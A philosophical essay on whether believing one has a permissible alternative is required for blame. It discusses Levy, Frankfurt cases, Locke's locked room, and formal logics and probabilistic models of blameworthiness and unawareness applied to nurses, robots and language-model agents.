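# Awareness of Alternatives as a Condition of Moral Responsibility, in People and in Artificial Agents

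## What is the awareness-of-alternatives condition?

The awareness-of-alternatives condition is the claim that an agent is blameworthy for an act only if it believed that at least one other permissible course of action was open to it. The claim is part of a wider philosophical debate about what people must know or believe before others can fairly blame them. In that debate, "responsible" means open to praise or blame for a particular act, rather than having a duty or being dependable. For a long time, philosophers thought the knowledge and belief requirements for responsibility were fairly simple and focused on free will instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), that has changed over the last twenty years or so because the demand for awareness raised difficulties of its own, some serious enough to put everyday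 blame in doubt.

In the encyclopedia's running example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. He had no good reason to press it, such as saving her from a bullet. Whether he is to blame depends on two conditions. The control condition, or freedom condition, concerns whether he acted freely. If somebody stronger forced his hand onto the button, he is not to blame. The epistemic condition concerns what he was aware of. If he pressed the button freely but mistook it for a light switch, it still seems wrong to blame him for Mary's injury. Philosophers usually hold that each condition is necessary for moral responsibility and that the two together are enough.

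### Four things to be aware of

To be responsible for hurting Mary, John may need to be aware of several things. He may need to know what he is doing under a suitable description, that is, that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it and not merely pressing a button. He may also need to be aware of the act's moral significance. Some philosophers require him to believe that what he is doing is wrong (*de dicto* awareness), while others require only that he be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will hurt Mary (*de re* awareness). He may need some belief about the consequences too, though writers disagree over whether he must foresee a broken arm or only that someone might get hurt, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen it. He may also need to be aware of alternatives, that is, to believe that he could have done something else that was permissible,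 such as leaving the button alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* has a similar list, with the belief "that X has an alternative Y" as a separate entry.

Awareness of alternatives concerns courses of action that John does not take, and he could be aware of his act, its significance and its consequences without being aware of any alternative. Suppose he knows that pressing the button will injure Mary, but believes that a device in his arm will press it for him if he holds back. Such situations are unusual. A person who does something normally believes that she could have refrained, and refraining is normally permissible, so most deliberate acts easily satisfy the condition. It makes a difference mainly when someone believes she has no acceptable alternative, or when she fails to do something that never occurred to her.

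### Levy's version, and who accepts it

The Stanford entry takes its statement of the condition from Neil Levy's book *Hard Luck* (2011). Levy allows that agents may not need "genuine access" to other possibilities when they choose, but he thinks they do need "epistemic access to a range of alternatives". That is, they must have believed that alternatives were available and understood the moral significance of those alternatives. A man in a locked room who thinks the door is unlocked has epistemic access to leaving but not genuine access. If the door is unlocked but he thinks it is locked, he has genuine access but not epistemic access, and only then can he appeal to Levy's condition as an excuse for staying.

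Levy uses the condition as a premise in a larger argument against blame in *Hard Luck*. According to Bailey's review of the book, Levy argues that people have too little control over their beliefs to be blameworthy for them, and that they mostly lack the beliefs blame requires, so hardly anyone deserves blame. Someone can accept the condition without accepting this conclusion, because the claim about control over beliefs is separate.

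The Stanford entry also names Jan Wieland and Alexander Guerrero as supporters. It cites Wieland's *The Epistemic Condition* (2017), his introduction to a collection of essays on the subject. Guerrero's support is less direct. His *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) defends a principle of caution, on which someone who knows that she does not know whether an organism has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. By "compels" he means roughly that she takes the moral reasons to be decisive. He adds that whether her belief is reasonable depends on what she takes her options to be. So a person who reasonably sees no acceptable alternative to killing escapes blame, as the awareness-of-alternatives condition would imply. But the principle is for people in moral doubt, and Guerrero's remark that they should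 use alternatives about which they are sure is advice on what to choose, not a general requirement for blame.

Carolina Sartorio rejects the condition. According to the Stanford entry, she argues in *Ignorance, alternative possibilities, and the epistemic conditions for responsibility* (2016) that agents can be blameworthy even if they know that they could not have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge does not interfere with their deliberation.

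### Why the alternative must be permissible

The agent must believe in an alternative that offers a way of avoiding wrongdoing. Suppose the only other thing John thinks he can do is push Mary off the treadmill by hand, which would hurt her just as badly. He then believes in an alternative, but taking it would also be wrong, and there would be little point in telling him that he should have done that instead.

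The exact wording of the condition matters when every option is wrong but some are worse than others. The usual version requires the agent to be aware of a permissible alternative, whereas *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a paper on how to define intention for computer programs, requires awareness that "more permissible alternatives existed". Someone who knowingly picks the worst option meets the comparative version, but under the usual version she seems to have an excuse she does not deserve. A defender of the usual version can reply that the least bad option is permissible when nothing better is available. That seems right to many moral philosophers, though not to those who believe that in some dilemmas every option is wrong.

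The word "permissible" also allows two readings of the condition. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners may believe that he could refuse, but mistakenly think that refusing would be a grave breach of duty. He satisfies the condition if he only has to believe he has an alternative that is in fact permissible, but not if he also has to believe that it is permissible. The stricter reading fits the thought that he must see an acceptable way out, but it implies the controversial view that moral mistakes can excuse in the way that mistakes of fact do.

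### The reasons for accepting it

The more widely shared reason for the condition is fairness. In his handbook chapter *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller sets out the underlying principle that a person is blameworthy for something only if it was reasonable to expect her to avoid it. He attributes to Levy an argument that builds on this principle. It is reasonable to expect someone to do a thing only if she can do it rationally, rather than by luck. What a person can do rationally depends on her own beliefs and attitudes, so she must see sufficient reason to do it. Miller reports the argument as it applies to people who do not realise they are doing wrong. Extending it to awareness of alternatives takes one more step, which is that a person can hardly see reason to take an option she does not believe she has. Someone who saw no way to avoid the act could therefore have avoided it only by accident,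 and blaming her would be unfair.

The step about rationality is doubtful. Many philosophers who accept the fairness principle hold that a person had a fair chance to avoid the act if she had the capacity to recognise the relevant reasons and the opportunity to use it, for instance enough evidence and time to reflect. On that reading, a woman who could easily have noticed the exit can be blamed even though she never believed there was one. The fairness principle therefore supports the awareness condition only if a person's own beliefs fix what others can reasonably expect of her. Quality-of-will theorists, who hold that people are blameworthy when their acts show ill will or a lack of concern for others, reject the fairness principle itself. On their view, a cruel man who believes he has no alternative may still be blameworthy, because his act may still show ill will.

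A different reason for the condition comes from what choosing badly involves. In a passage that Bailey quotes, Levy describes direct responsibility as responsibility for "a choice between options of conflicting moral valence", meaning that one option is morally better than another. On this picture, choosing badly means passing over a better option, and a person can't pass over an option she doesn't think she has. A similar thought lies behind the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Levy and Michael Zimmerman, that knowingly defying what one believes morality demands carries a special kind of guilt. It is hard to see how a person could defy a demand she thought she had no way to meet.

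Bailey doubts that responsibility has to involve a contrast of this kind. He asks why someone could not deserve blame for doing A without deserving it for doing A *rather than* B. On his deliberately simple account, "Jones did A rather than B" means only that Jones did A and did not do B. His reasons explain why he did A, and he did not do B because A and B exclude each other. The account does not require Jones to have been aware of B. Bailey objects to Levy's demand that an explanation of a choice cover the option not taken, not to the awareness condition itself, but his objection considerably weakens this second motive. Anyone who sees choosing as passing over alternatives has to say why doing something for bad reasons is not already enough for blame.

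### Belief, true belief or justified belief

Although philosophers speak of "awareness" and sometimes of a "knowledge condition", most do not require knowledge. The usual argument is Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. But the chemist who sold it to him is a notorious liar, known for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman was not justified in believing him and did not know that it was arsenic. He is surely no less to blame for not knowing. Some philosophers conclude that the condition requires only true belief. Others require justified or reasonable belief, which implies that Dorfman does not meet the condition. A third group, which includes Levy, thinks the belief need not even be true, because blame depends on what a person takes herself to be doing.

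Dorfman's case concerns his beliefs about the act, but the choice between these answers has a different effect when the belief is about alternatives. If the belief must be true, the alternative must exist, so the condition requires real access as well as epistemic access. Levy's concession that real access may be unnecessary fits only the view that mere belief is enough. Philosophers also disagree about whether the agent must have the belief consciously in mind at the time (an occurrent belief) or need only hold it (a dispositional belief). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Levy moved from the first position in 2011 to the second in 2014.

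### A separate requirement or part of control?

Levy also argues that the epistemic condition is "built right into" control rather than separate from it, so ignorance excuses because it removes control. In one of his cases, a grandfather gives Betty peanut butter, not knowing, through no fault of his own, that she is allergic to it. Levy holds that the grandfather is blameless for her reaction because he would have had control over it only if he had known of the allergy.

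Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that lack of control explains at most why the grandfather is blameless for the reaction. He also did something wrong freely and intentionally when he served the peanut butter, and he is blameless for that because he did not know it was wrong. To act freely, a person must know what she is doing, but she need not know its moral significance, so the epistemic condition adds a further requirement.

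Montminy's argument is about moral significance, and it does not settle whether awareness of alternatives is part of control or an extra requirement. The grandfather presumably knew that he could have served jam. On Montminy's account, a free agent must be able to recognise good reasons to do otherwise across a fair range of similar situations, must see some reason for what she does, and must know that she is doing it. None of these is a belief that another course is open now, so awareness of alternatives would be an extra requirement too. But if control is choosing between options, as Levy's picture suggests, then believing that one has options looks like part of control, more so than any other item on the list. The answer depends on the theory of control, though the verdict on a particular person will often be the same either way.

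### Direct and derivative blame

Some people are plainly to blame even though they lacked the relevant awareness, and the condition has to allow for them. In a case from Montminy, Shasta has been driving for more than ten hours, ignores her drooping eyelids, falls asleep and hits another car. While asleep, she is not aware of the other car or of anything she could do to avoid it. She is still to blame for the collision, because she is to blame for driving on when she felt sleepy. Her blame for the collision is derivative, meaning that it depends at least partly on her blame for something else. Her blame for driving on is direct, meaning that it does not depend on blame for anything else. Explaining derivative blame by direct blame is called tracing.

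The awareness-of-alternatives condition applies only to direct blame, so Shasta is no counterexample to it. When she ignored her symptoms, she presumably believed that she could pull over. Likewise, a paramedic who cannot use a defibrillator on a patient in cardiac arrest because she did not pay attention in class may see no way of helping, yet she can be to blame for failing to help if she was to blame for not learning. Holly Smith calls an earlier act or omission that leaves the agent ignorant later a "benighting act". John's might be throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Since a benighting act must itself be blameworthy, the same question arises about what the agent was aware of at that earlier time, and some philosophers have argued from this regress that people are blameworthy for very little.

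### Policies, language models and agents

An artificial agent such as a robot usually learns a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At a junction, a delivery robot's policy might give turning left a probability of 0.9, turning right 0.1 and stopping 0. These numbers are its action distribution in that situation, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that scored better more likely. Designers often fix the list of possible actions beforehand. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, similarly models options as the values that an action variable can take. He assumes that a system has control whenever its program runs correctly, and his epistemic condition requires the agent to believe that it could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by taking a different action. Because every possibility that the agent considers has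 the same variables and values, it cannot be unaware of any listed action and can be wrong only about what each action would cause.

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer or essay is complete. By itself, a language model produces only text. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that a system can generate the sentence "action A is better than action B" without having done either action. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. Software reads the model's output for commands, such as searching the web or deleting a file, carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues.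 The model's output can therefore have effects beyond the text. The agent's options are whatever it could bring about through some sequence of commands, and nobody lists them in advance, so an agent can have a good option available that appears nowhere in its text.

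## How does knowing one's options differ from knowing the consequences?

Ruth is a nurse whose patient is having a seizure that will not stop. The only treatment she knows of is a sedative, and she knows that the dose he needs will very probably stop his breathing. She believes that he will certainly die without it, so she gives it, and he dies. She does not know that the ward stocks a drug that would have ended the seizure without hurting him. On another ward, Dana faces the same emergency and knows about both drugs. She reaches for the sedative because it is nearer, and a smudged label makes her think the vial is a tenth of its real strength. Her patient dies too. Ruth was unaware of an acceptable alternative, while Dana was unaware that the sedative would probably kill her patient.

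Dana's excuse is that she did not know what her act would do. It covers both the death and giving a lethal dose, which she did not think she was doing. Her knowledge of the safer drug counts for little against her, since she thought both drugs were safe and had no reason to prefer one. But if the label was legible and she didn't look, her ignorance may itself be culpable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide (though not universal) agreement that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse.

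Ruth knew what the dose would do, so her only excuse is that she had never heard of the other drug. That excuses her for choosing the sedative over that drug, but not for passing over the options she knew about. If she knew that she could fetch a breathing mask or ring for a doctor, she is to blame for doing neither. Unlike Dana, she also had a reason to look for another option, because she foresaw the death. If she had a fair chance of finding one and did not look, she may be to blame for that too.

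Ruth's case also shows why awareness of alternatives still matters when an agent foresees harm. Many harmful acts are wrong only because something better was available. Ruth knows that the dose will probably kill, but as far as she can tell, giving it is the least bad thing to do. Some philosophers require only that an agent be aware of the features that make her act wrong. They have to decide whether the presence of a safer drug in the cupboard is one of those features. If it is, then awareness of moral significance already includes some awareness of alternatives. If it isn't, Ruth seems to be blameworthy, unless awareness of alternatives is a further requirement.

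The two kinds of knowledge are not sharply distinct. Suppose Ruth knows about the safer drug but wrongly believes that her patient is allergic to it, so she knows the option but is mistaken about its consequences. Discussions of foresight usually concern the consequences of the act performed, but an agent also needs some idea of what her other options would do, or she won't recognize any of them as a better choice. Levy's version of the condition allows for this, since it requires agents to understand the significance of their alternatives. So Ruth's excuse is much the same as before, even though she now knows all her options.

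### Knowing that there is a way out and knowing which it is

Now suppose the safer drug is in a cabinet with a four-digit keypad. Ruth knows that the drug is inside and that some code opens the door, but she doesn't know the code and has time for only one attempt. In a sense, she believes that another permissible course of action is open to her, because she knows that one of the 10,000 codes she could type would save her patient. But it would be absurd to blame her for not typing the correct code, 4821, even though she is able to press those keys.

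Ruth knows that some code opens the cabinet, but she does not know which one. The phrase "having an alternative" blurs the difference between knowing that such a code exists and knowing what it is. Read literally, the awareness-of-alternatives condition requires only the first, which is weaker. The missing knowledge is often easy to get. If a colleague who knows the code is sitting at the next desk, asking him is an option Ruth knows how to take, and she has no excuse for not asking.

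Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao have built this distinction into a formal logic, a language with exact rules for when its sentences are true. In an earlier version, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), they count a group as blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. One of their examples is a grandfather who left a gun where a four-year-old could reach it. He did not force the shooting that followed, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. This definition works well enough when everybody knows everything relevant about the situation. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), they argue that when people lack information, the group must also have known that it had such a strategy and what the strategy was.

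They give the example of a truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. A car on the other road can avoid the truck by slowing down if the truck is going fast, or by speeding up if it is going slowly. The car's driver can see that the truck is in trouble, but she can't judge its speed. She knows that one of the two moves will work and picks the wrong one. She is blamable for the crash on the earlier definition, because the right move was available, but not on the later one. A self-driving car is blamable if it receives the truck's exact speed by radio, works out which move is safe, and makes the other one.

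The definition describes a single round of play. A game has a set of initial states, which are the ways things might stand before anyone acts, and an agent may be unable to tell some of these states apart. A play consists of an initial state $\alpha$, a choice of action for every agent $\delta$, and an outcome $\omega$. With $P$ for the set of possible plays and $B_C\varphi$ for "group $C$ is blamable for $\varphi$", the rule is that $B_C\varphi$ is true of a play $(\alpha,\delta,\omega)$ if and only if

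$$\varphi \text{ is true of } (\alpha,\delta,\omega), \text{ and } \exists s\ \forall(\alpha',\delta',\omega')\in P:\ \text{if } \alpha\sim_C\alpha' \text{ and } s=_C\delta', \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is false of } (\alpha',\delta',\omega').$$

Here $s$ assigns an action to each member of $C$, $s=_C\delta'$ means that the members carry out $s$ in the play, and $\alpha\sim_C\alpha'$ means that no member can tell the two states apart. In words, a group is blamable for something if it happened and the group had a combination of actions that would have prevented it in every state the group could not rule out.

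For Ruth and the lock there are 10,000 initial states, one for each code the cabinet might have, and she can't tell any of them apart. She can either give the sedative, or type one code and use the safer drug if the door opens. She gives the sedative and the patient dies. Typing 4821 would have prevented the death in the actual state, so she is blamable under the earlier definition. But each code works in only one of the 10,000 states, so no single action would prevent the death in every state she can't rule out, and she is not blamable under the later definition. If a colleague had texted her the code, only the actual state would be left, typing 4821 would work in it, and she would be blamable under the later definition too.

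Whether Ruth knows a strategy also depends on how many attempts she can make. With unlimited time, trying every code in turn would work whatever the code was, so if the game includes that as an action, she does know a strategy. At three seconds a code, though, it would take her a little over eight hours, which is too long to help with a seizure.

For groups, the definition pools what the members know. Suppose Ruth knows the first two digits and the hospital porter knows the last two. Each has a hundred possible codes, but only one code fits what both of them know. The definition therefore makes the pair blamable for the death, even if they have never spoken, although neither is blamable individually. That may be a reasonable verdict on a badly organised ward, but the pair is not aware of an alternative in the sense that philosophers such as Levy have in mind, because nobody on the ward believes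 that 4821 is the right code.

Information can also come from the order in which people act. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, still interpret "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the other agents do. In one of their examples, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If they decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump. If the second factory decides later and sees that the first has held back, it can guarantee their survival by holding back too, so it is responsible if it dumps. The second factory could hold back in both cases, but its managers know that this will be enough only when they have seen the first factory hold back.

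Dana is a harder case for the logic of blameworthiness. The logic can't represent false beliefs, because it assumes that an agent can never rule out the state she is actually in. Dana was sure that the vial was weak, but a model of her case can only treat her as unable to tell a weak vial from a strong one. The safer drug would have prevented the death in both states, and she knew how to give it, so the logic makes her blamable. She would be equally blamable if only one vial in a million had the wrong strength. The definition therefore handles Ruth's missing code well but gets Dana's missing foresight wrong. It also seems too lenient in requiring a guarantee. If Ruth had narrowed the code down to two candidates and still didn't bother to try either, she wouldn't be blamable for the death, since neither code was certain to work. Both problems arise because the logic leaves out probability.

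### How much blame, and compared with what?

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, puts a number between 0 and 1 on an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome. The starting point is how much more likely the agent's act made the outcome than some other act would have. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the bad outcome results from the act $a$, and $p(a')$ the probability that it results from another action $a'$, the difference is

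$$d(a,a') = \max(0,\ p(a)-p(a')).$$

The maximum is there so that the difference is zero, and not negative, when the other action would have been worse. Costs come in next. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he let Tom die. The difference is 1, the largest possible, yet people do not usually blame Bob. So the formula discounts the difference by the extra cost of the alternative. With $c(a)$ for the expected cost of an action, the blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

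$$d(a,a')\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\ 0)}{N},$$

where $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger $N$ is, the less costs matter, and the authors accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that this gives for any $a'$.

Ruth's blameworthiness depends heavily on the list of actions. Assume that all costs are zero, so that the fraction is 1. The full dose of the sedative carries a 0.9 probability of death, and giving nothing carries a probability of 1. If these are her only two actions, the difference is zero and so is her blameworthiness. If she also knows that she could give half the dose, with a 0.2 probability of death, and gives the full dose anyway, her blameworthiness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The safer drug that she has never thought of carries a probability of 0. If the list includes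 it, her blameworthiness rises to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9; otherwise it stays at 0.7.

This disagreement shows up only when the extra cost of the safer drug is below about 22 per cent of $N$. At 30 per cent, for example, its contribution would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is less than the 0.7 from the half dose, so it would make no difference whether the unseen drug was on the list.

The paper compares the act with every other action that the agent "could have performed". Read literally, that includes giving the safer drug, since Ruth could have given it. But the actions are the possible values of a variable, which the modeller fixes in advance, as they are for Beckers. If the modeller lists only the actions that the agent believes she has, someone who sees no alternative has a blameworthiness of zero, as the awareness-of-alternatives condition implies. If the modeller lists everything the agent could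 in fact do, the condition is false. The formula does not determine which list to use, because it applies only once the modeller has chosen one.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar choice about probabilities. They describe a doctor who honestly believes that a medicine is safe for a patient with a heart condition, because he was too lazy to read the warnings. The patient dies. They say it is not reasonable to judge the doctor by his own probabilities, and that one should use those he would have had if he had read the literature. The same goes for Dana if her label was legible. Her own estimate might put the danger of the vial at one in a thousand, which makes her blameworthiness at most 0.001, whereas the estimate she should have had makes it 0.9. The paper has no similar rule for options that the agent should have thought of, although the mathematics would allow one. The modeller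 can therefore correct Dana's careless view of the consequences but has no rule for correcting Ruth's careless view of her options.

It seems wrong to me to count an overlooked option as a costly one, even though the list of possible costs includes cognitive effort, along with time, emotional strain and danger.

The cost in the formula is the cost of performing an action, and the safer drug was hard to think of but no harder to give than the sedative. Also, because $N$ is larger than any cost, a cost can reduce an option's contribution but never remove it, so an agent who could not possibly have thought of the option would still bear some blame for not choosing it.

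In the lock case, the formula gives more sensible results than requiring a guarantee does. Typing one code at random leaves a 0.9999 probability of death, which is worse than the sedative, so Ruth is not to blame for leaving the keypad alone. If she had narrowed the code down to two candidates, trying one would have cut the probability of death to 0.5, and her blameworthiness for giving the sedative would be 0.4.

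Neither approach explains what makes an outcome bad. Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, so the formula gives Bob a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for Tom's being alive, as the paper itself points out. The numbers are meaningful only after someone has identified an outcome worth avoiding.

### Being unaware and being unsure

When Ruth faces the keypad, she is unsure which code is right, but she has 10,000 possibilities in mind and can give each a probability. In the original case, the question of whether the ward stocks a safer drug has never occurred to her. This is unawareness, which differs from uncertainty and even from giving something a probability of zero. A nurse who had concluded from an out-of-date stock list that there was no such drug would act exactly as Ruth did, but that nurse would have a mistaken opinion about whether the ward stocked one, while Ruth has no opinion about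 it.

Game theorists' standard methods for modeling players who lack information, which go back to John Harsanyi, assume that every player is aware of all the possible moves. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this is often unrealistic. Some companies count on customers not knowing that they can complain, and some investors have never heard of certain tax-avoidance strategies. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player her own version of the game, containing only the sequences of moves she is aware of.

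In their simplest example, player A can stop the game, in which case both players get 1, or pass the turn to player B. B has two replies. One leaves A with 0, and A would be glad to pass if she knew that B would choose the other. But if A is unaware of that other reply, she will sensibly stop. She knows all her own moves, but she misjudges where passing would lead because she is unaware of something B can do. A person can therefore be unaware of consequences as well as options. Ruth might know that she can ring the pharmacy but never have considered that the pharmacist can unlock the cabinet from his desk.

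A person can also suspect that there are moves she can't name. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a placeholder, a "virtual" move, to the player's version of the game, along with her best guess about what would follow from it. She might put off a decision, hoping to learn more. A general who suspects that the enemy has a weapon he can't imagine might offer peace. Like Ruth at the keypad, they know that something exists without knowing which thing it is, but their case is more extreme because Ruth could list all the candidates.

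Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study how an agent in this position might find the missing option. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The agent normally knows all its actions, but here it knows only some of them and has an extra action, "explore", which may turn up a new one. They set aside agents that, like Ruth in the original case, do not know that there are actions they are unaware of, since these agents will do the best they can with the actions they know.

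How well exploring works depends on the discovery probability, $D(j,t)$, the chance of finding a new action on the $t$-th attempt when $j$ actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability can rise with each failure, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has fewer places left to try. Ruth's chances at the keypad would rise in the same way if she had time to work through the codes. The probability can also fall with each failure, as when a mathematician looks for a proof and begins to doubt that one exists.

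In one of the paper's examples the agent knows that there is exactly one undiscovered action and knows that it pays better than anything it can do now. The chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and in general $1/(t+1)^2$. The probability that the agent still hasn't found it after $t$ attempts is

$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\dots\times\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

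The probability that the agent has still not found the action is 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.55 after ten, and it never falls to one half. So however long the agent searches, it is more likely than not to miss an action that it knows exists and is worth having. More generally, an agent can provably learn to act almost as well as possible if the probabilities of discovering a single missing action have an infinite sum over all attempts. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this.

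The model uses rewards in place of right and wrong, so it can't be used to assign blame. But it is relevant to the common complaint that somebody "could have thought of it". Effort alone may not have been enough, because whether she could have thought of it also depends on how the search works. It also matters whether she knows how many options there are. An agent that has found five actions may not know whether a sixth exists, and so can't tell whether to keep looking.

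These models leave open what it means for a machine to be aware of an action. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) define a robot as aware of an action if it identifies the action as potentially useful, either because its designers programmed the action in or because it has simulated it. A useful action is one that changes the robot's state without wrecking the robot or putting it out of control. Even ten basic postures, combined in sequences of up to five steps, give a humanoid robot 111,110 possible movements, and most movements of a real robot make it fall over. A robot that has only walking movements programmed in, and has never tried or simulated running, is unaware of running, even if its joints could manage it.

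One test of the approach used a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk, starting from little more than the number of its joints and how far each could move. The exploring algorithm found several stable gaits, which carried the robot five metres to the edge of the arena at up to 0.083 metres per second. A method that tried random sequences of movements found no stable gait in 24 hours and never got further than 0.342 metres. Another, which looked for useful movements and then repeated them, found one stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. The robot was physically able to walk from the start, and the search made it aware of walking in the paper's sense.

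That sense is weaker than the one in the awareness-of-alternatives condition. An agent can identify a movement as useful without believing that it is available now, let alone permissible. But the definition separates the actions a machine can output from those it has picked out as worth considering. The same distinction matters for a trained policy, which may give some probability to every action on its list.

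## Must the option one believes in really exist?

Ruth had an option that she did not believe in, because her ward stocked a safer drug that she had never heard of. People also believe in options that they do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes two smokers who are wrong in opposite ways about whether they can resist a cigarette. Fred feels that he can resist and then decides to smoke, but his craving is so strong that he could not have held out. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes, though she would have managed it with a bit of effort.

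An option may or may not exist, and the agent may or may not believe in it, which gives four combinations.

| | The agent believes in the option | The agent does not believe in the option |
|---|---|---|
| **The option exists** | John, who knows that he could leave the treadmill button alone | Fanny; Ruth |
| **The option does not exist** | Fred; Locke's man in the locked room; Jones in Frankfurt's case | A prisoner who knows that his cell is locked |

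People in the right-hand column can be in different states of mind. Fanny considered resisting and wrongly ruled it out, whereas Ruth never thought of the safer drug.

The awareness-of-alternatives condition limits direct blame to people who believed they had an alternative. A much older principle, that nobody is responsible for what he could not avoid, limits it to people who really had one. Someone who accepts both can directly blame only people who had an alternative and believed they did. Someone who accepts only the awareness condition can also directly blame people who wrongly believed they had one. The two best-known examples of such people come from John Locke and Harry Frankfurt.

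### Locke's locked room

In 1689 Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room and locked in with a person he has been longing to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke says that he stays voluntarily even though he is not free to leave. Locke never says outright that the man thinks he could leave, but he suggests it by saying that the man "prefers his stay to going away".

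Nobody would blame the man for enjoying a conversation, so suppose he has promised to collect his daughter from school, remembers the promise and keeps talking. If he is to blame for staying even though he could not have left, then people can be to blame for things they could not avoid.

The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to E. J. Lowe, is that the man both stays in the room and decides to stay. He could not avoid staying, because the door was locked, and it is not at all clear that he is to blame for it, since his daughter would have waited at the gate whatever he did. He does seem blameworthy for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door.

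If Lowe is right, the man's place in the table depends on what he is blamed for. He wrongly believes that he can leave, but he can decide to leave and presumably knows that he can. An example can show that an option need not exist only if it makes the decision impossible as well as the act.

### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, set out to refute the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. He called this the principle of alternate possibilities, though most writers now say "alternative". Hardly anyone doubted it at the time, and it was an essential step in a famous argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism is true and leaves nobody able to do otherwise, and responsibility requires that ability, then nobody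 is responsible for anything.

Frankfurt thought that the principle owed its appeal to a narrow range of examples. In a case of hypnosis, the suggestion that makes an act unavoidable also causes it. But something can make an act unavoidable without causing it. Suppose that Jones decides to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones has an excuse if he panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him, even though he would have given in to the threat had he decided differently. A critic can answer that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man who stays hidden.

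Frankfurt does not specify the act, but many later versions of his example make it a murder. Black wants Jones to kill Smith but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the murder, he will make Jones decide to commit it and carry it out. He may use a potion, hypnosis, direct interference with Jones's brain, or any other method that would leave Jones really unable to do anything else. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons and does so, without Black intervening.

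Jones could not have done otherwise, but in Frankfurt's view he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence does nothing to explain why he acted. Jones would have killed Smith in the same way and for the same reasons if Black had been absent. A machine or natural force could take Black's place in the example. Frankfurt proposed a weaker principle instead, on which a person is excused if he did something *only* because he could not have done otherwise. This principle excuses the hypnotist's victim but not Jones.

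Frankfurt doesn't state what Jones believes about his options, but the story depends on Black staying hidden. In John Martin Fischer's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black is a neurosurgeon who has hidden a device in Jones's brain, and Jones "knows nothing of this". So Jones, like most murderers, thinks he could still decide not to kill. He has no alternative but believes he has one, so he meets the awareness condition. If the example works, it refutes the claim that the option must exist, but not the claim that the agent must believe in it.

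Frankfurt's reasoning does not carry over directly from facts to beliefs. It depends on Jones deliberating the same way with or without Black, whereas a person's beliefs about her options usually affect how she deliberates. Someone who is sure that the door is locked, for example, does not consider leaving. But such a belief can also have no effect on deliberation, and Sartorio's variant, in which the agent knows that he has no alternative, relies on this possibility.

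### Was there something else that Jones could have avoided?

Many defenders of the principle agree that Jones deserves blame but think Frankfurt is wrong about what he deserves it for. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, since Black would have made him do it. But he could have avoided killing Smith *on his own*, without Black's intervention. If that is what he is to blame for, the case is not a counterexample to the principle.

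Carl Ginet worked out a reply of this kind in 1996. As Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet’s Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, explains it, Ginet begins with the timing. Black must want Smith dead by some deadline, and he will step in only if Jones has not decided by then. To know whether he can stay out of it, he needs a sign that guarantees the murder. Suppose the sign is Jones's getting into his car. Ginet then sets three conditions:

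- Jones could have prevented the sign.
- Jones knew how to prevent it.
- Jones knew that once the sign occurred, he would be unable to avoid killing Smith.

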